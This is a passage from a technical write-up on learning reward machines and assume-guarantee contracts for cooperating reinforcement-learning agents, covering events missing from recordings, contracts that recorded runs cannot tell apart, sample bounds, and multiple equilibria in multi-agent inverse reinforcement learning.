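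Say A₃ tries to move forward 10% of the time before the press and 90% of the time after it, and otherwise stays put. If a third of the recorded visits with an empty history come after the press, the observer estimates the probability of moving forward as

(2/3 × 0.1) + (1/3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.37.

A₃ doesn't act this way at either node. In general, the observer's estimate is

Σ P(u | s, σ) · π(a | s, u),

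where the sum runs over all nodes u that are possible after the recorded history σ.

This causes two errors. The learner can't separate the nodes before and after the press, because their recorded histories are identical. It may also separate histories that it shouldn't. Suppose no green press occurs in the first five steps, but half of the visits after 15 steps of waiting follow one. The estimated probability of moving forward is then 0.1 after the short wait and 0.5 after the long one. By the lemma, the two waits would belong to different nodes, and the learner might build a machine that counts steps. Ignoring repeated labels would prevent the second error but not the first.

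More data doesn't help, because the difference is real but its cause is missing from the record. With five actions and α = 0.001, about 138 visits after each wait are enough to confirm the difference. Weighted MAX-SAT can discard some false negative examples. In the robot arm experiment, 1.9% of the 1,472 examples were false at α = 0.001, and the solver still found the same machines as it did without them. A missing event is harder to handle because it can produce consistent false examples throughout the data.

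Adding green to A₃'s record fixes both errors. The probability of moving forward is now 0.1 after an empty history and 0.9 after green, however long A₃ has waited. A₃'s own four events determine the node of its machine, so the lemma applies again. Shehab and colleagues note that finding the nodes and transitions doesn't require knowing the environment's transition probabilities. It therefore doesn't matter that A₂ decides when the green region opens.

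The same idea suggests a way to find missing events. Start with the events an agent causes itself, and compare its actions in the same position after the same recorded history. If they depend on what a teammate has done, add the smallest set of events that removes the difference. The set has to be small because, while red is missing from A₁'s record, green also helps predict when A₁ will move. For the buttons task, the result should be:

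| Agent | Events it causes | Events it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | yellow, goal | red |
| A₂ | green, A₂ on or off red, red (with A₃) | yellow |
| A₃ | A₃ on or off red, red (with A₂) | green |

Neary and colleagues chose these local event sets by hand. The last column suggests the interface between the agents, meaning the events likely to appear in each agent's assumption.

Successful runs can never violate the condition for a valid division in Henry and colleagues' alphabet refinement, but this test can work on them because it uses the agents' actions as well as the order of events. It still can't find a signal that nobody recorded. If a lamp lights up whenever A₂ presses green, the test also can't determine whether A₃ is watching the lamp or the button.

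Work on games supports the need to know what each agent can observe. Li, Chiu and colleagues point out in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* that each agent's equilibrium path depends on the game's information pattern as well as on the agent's costs.

Methods for unreliable recordings address a different problem. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) generate a group of possible traces around each recorded one by changing a limited number of entries, then look for the smallest temporal formula consistent with at least one trace in every group. When data were uncertain, their method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. But if green is missing from every trace, a formula that ignores green may fit them all, so the method would not need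 to restore the event.

### Failures that nobody recorded

Even a complete record can leave the contracts open. Suppose that in every recorded run, red follows yellow within 30 steps and A₁ reaches the goal. Consider two contracts with the same guarantee, that A₁ presses yellow and reaches the goal:

- **Patient contract:** assumes that if A₁ presses yellow, red follows eventually.
- **Impatient contract:** assumes that if A₁ presses yellow, red follows within 40 steps.

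| Run | Patient contract | Impatient contract |
|---|---|---|
| Red after 30 steps, A₁ reaches the goal | Holds | Holds |
| Red after 60 steps, A₁ reaches the goal | Holds | Holds |
| Red after 60 steps, A₁ has left and never reaches the goal | Broken | Holds |

Both assumptions and the guarantee hold in every recorded run, so every run satisfies both contracts. No number of additional runs of the same kind could distinguish the two contracts.

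To distinguish the two contracts, A₂ and A₃ could deliberately wait until 60 steps after yellow to press red. If A₁ gave up, the patient contract would be false. If A₁ still reached the goal, both contracts would hold, but we would have evidence that A₁ can be relied on in more situations. A late press cannot refute the impatient contract, because that contract requires nothing of A₁ once its assumption fails.

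If A₁ gives up after a fixed wait of between 31 and 286 steps, an experimenter can find the limit in eight tests by halving the range each time. The active method of Shehab and colleagues also saves data by making queries in stages, though its queries are about extensions of trajectories. But testing a contract requires control over the teammates, and if the agent acts partly at random, the experimenter would need many runs at each delay.

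The experiment is still needed even after a reward machine has been learned. If A₁'s actions depend only on its position and the current node of its four-node machine, A₁ will be as patient after 60 steps as after 20. However, a machine with a fifth node for "has waited more than 40 steps" would fit the recordings equally well, and the learner rejects it only because it is larger. Choosing the smaller machine is reasonable for summarising a task, but its size is weak evidence about how an agent will react when its teammates fail.

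The agent may not have a settled response to such a failure. Neary and colleagues train each agent with idealised teammates who always send the signal eventually. With a 0.3 chance of a signal at each step, a wait of more than 30 steps occurs about once in 44,000 waits. Even if an agent's policy depended on waiting time, the agent would have had almost no practice with long delays, so its reaction to one could be an accident of training.

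Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, prove a similar limit for constraints between agents, such as the minimum distance between two robots. They assume that the agents' costs are known and that each demonstration is a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by slightly changing its own path. If the other constraints already keep the agents strictly within two possible values of a limit, both values allow exactly the same demonstrations. For example, if walls keep two robots three metres apart, no demonstration can show whether their safety distance is one metre or two. Teammates who always deliver similarly limit what an observer can learn about A₁.

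Zhang and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by calling a plan safe only if it is safe under every parameter value that fits the demonstrations. They prove that such a plan is safe under the true value. The same approach would work for contracts of the form "red follows within k steps". A designer would rely on A₁ only if red came within 30 steps, the longest recorded delay.

Their experiments used demonstrations that reached the unknown limits, and in simulation the method recovered the true values for several kinds of constraint. For spherical collision limits, the solver took 0.03 seconds with 2 agents and 6.24 seconds with 100. For box-shaped limits, it took 0.06 seconds with 2 agents and 5.37 seconds with 10. On real ground robots, imperfect demonstrations made the recovered boxes less accurate, but the cautious plans were still safe. These results suggest that inference can remain practical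 with many agents if the learner knows the cost functions and the general form of the constraints, but they don't cover tasks with memory.

### How much harder is a team to identify?

For one agent, histories of |S| · u_max² labels are always enough to find the nodes and transitions. The same bound applies to a team if the learner treats it as one large agent. With 16 positions for each of the three agents, there are 16³ = 4,096 joint states. The team's machine has eight nodes, so the sufficient depth is

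4,096 × 8² = 262,144.

Which regions are open depends on earlier button presses, but the node of the team's machine records this, so the proof still works.

This is only an upper bound, and the patrol needed a depth of 6, not 256. In the buttons task, six events lead from the initial node to the final one, so histories of about ten events might be enough if the learner can ignore the steps between events. Nobody appears to have tested this.

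The calculation also assumes that the team follows one jointly optimal policy, so the same joint state and team node always give the same joint-action probabilities. A team would violate this assumption if its members were still learning or if it switched between ways of dividing the work.

Each comparison also needs more data for a team than for a single agent. A team of three agents, each with five actions, has 125 joint actions. With α = 0.001, confirming an observed gap of 0.4 takes about 4,700 visits to each pair of joint state and history, compared with about 550 for a single agent with five actions.

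Studying each agent separately would reduce the depth bound to 16 × 4² = 256 for A₁ and A₃, and to 16 × 5² = 400 for A₂. These smaller bounds hold for recordings of solo training in which simulated signals can arrive at any step, but they may not hold for recordings of the real team. The proof cuts repeated sections out of a run. If most of A₁'s wait is cut, A₂ and A₃ may not have time to reach the red button, so the shorter run may be impossible for the real team.

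Even unlimited joint data might not recover the designer's eight-node machine. Nodes u₂ to u₅ record who is standing on the red button, which the agents' positions already show. Each joint state can occur at no more than one of these nodes, so the data never include a negative example that separates them. A solver that looks for the smallest machine can therefore merge all four, leaving at most five nodes. The smaller machine still gives the right reward for every sequence that can occur.

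### Several equilibria

A jointly optimal team is a special case. When agents choose their policies separately, researchers usually assume the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria, and an observer may see only one.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose Stag or Hare. Suppose an observer sees both choose Stag. This shows only that neither player would gain by switching to Hare alone. It puts no limit on the rewards when both choose Hare, or on what a player earns for choosing Stag while the other chooses Hare. All three sets of rewards below fit the observation:

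| Both Stag | One Stag, one Hare | Both Hare | Equilibria without random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 each | 0 each | 1 each | Both Stag, or both Hare |
| 2 each | 0 each | −1 each | Both Stag |
| 2 each | −1 for Stag, 2 for Hare | −10 each | Both Stag, or one of each |

The first row is one of Freihaut and Ramponi's versions of the game, and the other two are rewards that an observer might wrongly infer. With one agent, policy-equivalent rewards at least lead to the same behaviour in the original environment, but in this game the two alternatives change which other outcomes are stable.

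Sharing a reward doesn't solve this problem. In the first row, the players always earn the same amount, so they could be a team, but they might still settle on Hare because neither gains by switching alone. An observer who assumes that the team is jointly optimal would wrongly conclude that Hare is the better choice for the team.

For a single agent, an entropy bonus leaves only one optimal policy. Freihaut and Ramponi use the same device and take the resulting game to have one equilibrium, but this requires a large enough bonus. In the first row, suppose both players choose Stag with probability x. Stag then earns 4x − 1 more than Hare on average, so at equilibrium

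x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4x − 1)/λ)).

With λ = 1, the only solution is about 0.94. With λ = 0.2, there are three solutions, at about 0.008, 0.17 and 1. So with the same rewards and λ = 0.2, the players might almost always choose Hare or almost always choose Stag.

Even if there is only one equilibrium, behaviour reveals only an average reward. Let μ(a | s) and ν(b | s) be the two players' policies, and let V be the first player's value function. Freihaut and Ramponi show that

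Σ ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ Σ ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′),

where the sums run over the second player's actions b and, on the right, also over next states s′. The left side is the first player's reward for action a, averaged over what the second player does. Suppose A₃ is on the red button half the time. A reward of 10 for A₂ stepping onto the button only when A₃ is there has the same average as a reward of 5 whether A₃ is there or not. The first reward makes A₂ depend on A₃ and the second doesn't, which is exactly the difference a contract should capture.

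Freihaut and Ramponi can identify the reward up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and the reward is a sum of two parts, each depending on only one player's action. Cooperative tasks such as pressing the red button together don't have this form, because neither agent's action earns any reward without the other's.

They also give the first bounds on how many samples multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning needs. For two players with an entropy bonus, the number grows in proportion to

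|S| · |A| · |B| / (ε² · Δ⁴),

leaving out the terms for the discount factor and the size of the rewards, as well as logarithmic factors. Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions, ε is the allowed error, and Δ is a lower limit on the probability of every action. Each extra player multiplies the bound by that player's number of actions, and halving Δ multiplies it by 16. The bound also requires a simulator that can sample any state and joint action, so it doesn't apply directly to a fixed set of recordings.

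### Players with their own reward machines

Work on reward machines in games assumes the machines are already known. In *Reinforcement Learning With Reward Machines in Stochastic Games*, Hu, Gaglione and colleagues (2023) study two players who try to capture each other on a 6-by-6 grid, each with its own reward machine. In the first test, the first player must reach its own power base, then its opponent's, and then catch the opponent. The second player only has to reach its own base before catching the first.

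Their algorithm, QRM-SG, learns in a product process whose states are triples (s, vₑ, vₐ) of an environment state and a node from each player's reward machine. At every step, each player estimates both players' action values and computes an equilibrium from them. QRM-SG reached a Nash equilibrium in all three tests, after about 7,500, 1,000 and 1,500 episodes. Only one of the four baselines reached one, and only in the first test, after 12,000 episodes. The convergence proof requires the game at each learning step to have either an outcome that is best for both players or a saddle point, where neither player gains by deviating and neither loses if the other deviates. Hu and colleagues leave learning the reward machines to future work.

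Each player's policy in this setting also depends on both players' nodes, so when a player acts differently in the same state after two histories, an observer can conclude only that the pair (vₑ, vₐ) differs. For example, if the first player starts to flee when its opponent reaches a power base, its own machine may have changed node, or the player may expect the opponent to attack. The same ambiguity would arise with any number of agents in the baseline in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022), which also lets each agent's action depend on every agent's node.

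*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents a newer method in which each agent needs to know its own reward machine but not the others'. The agents learn to predict what the others will do, and the algorithms provably converge when they store values in tables. Predicting actions is enough to play well, but it doesn't recover the other agents' reward machines.

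Cooperation may also depend on incentives that an observer can't see. In *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (2024), a designer uses a reward machine to give players extra rewards and change which equilibria arise. If A₂ pressed the green button only because of such a reward, a contract inferred from its behaviour could fail once the rewards stopped.

Designers write the existing contracts for strategic agents rather than learning them from data. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) uses specifications of the form □φ_A ⇒ □φ_G, which require a robot to maintain φ_G as long as the other agent maintains φ_A. Inferring φ_A from recordings would again require runs in which the other agent violates it.

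Changing a player's partner could help with both problems. An experimenter could pair the first player with a scripted partner whose actions depend only on the current state. If the player knew the script and planned accordingly, the partner would be part of its environment. The single-agent lemma would then apply to the player's own machine, and a second script in which the partner didn't cooperate would test the player's contract.
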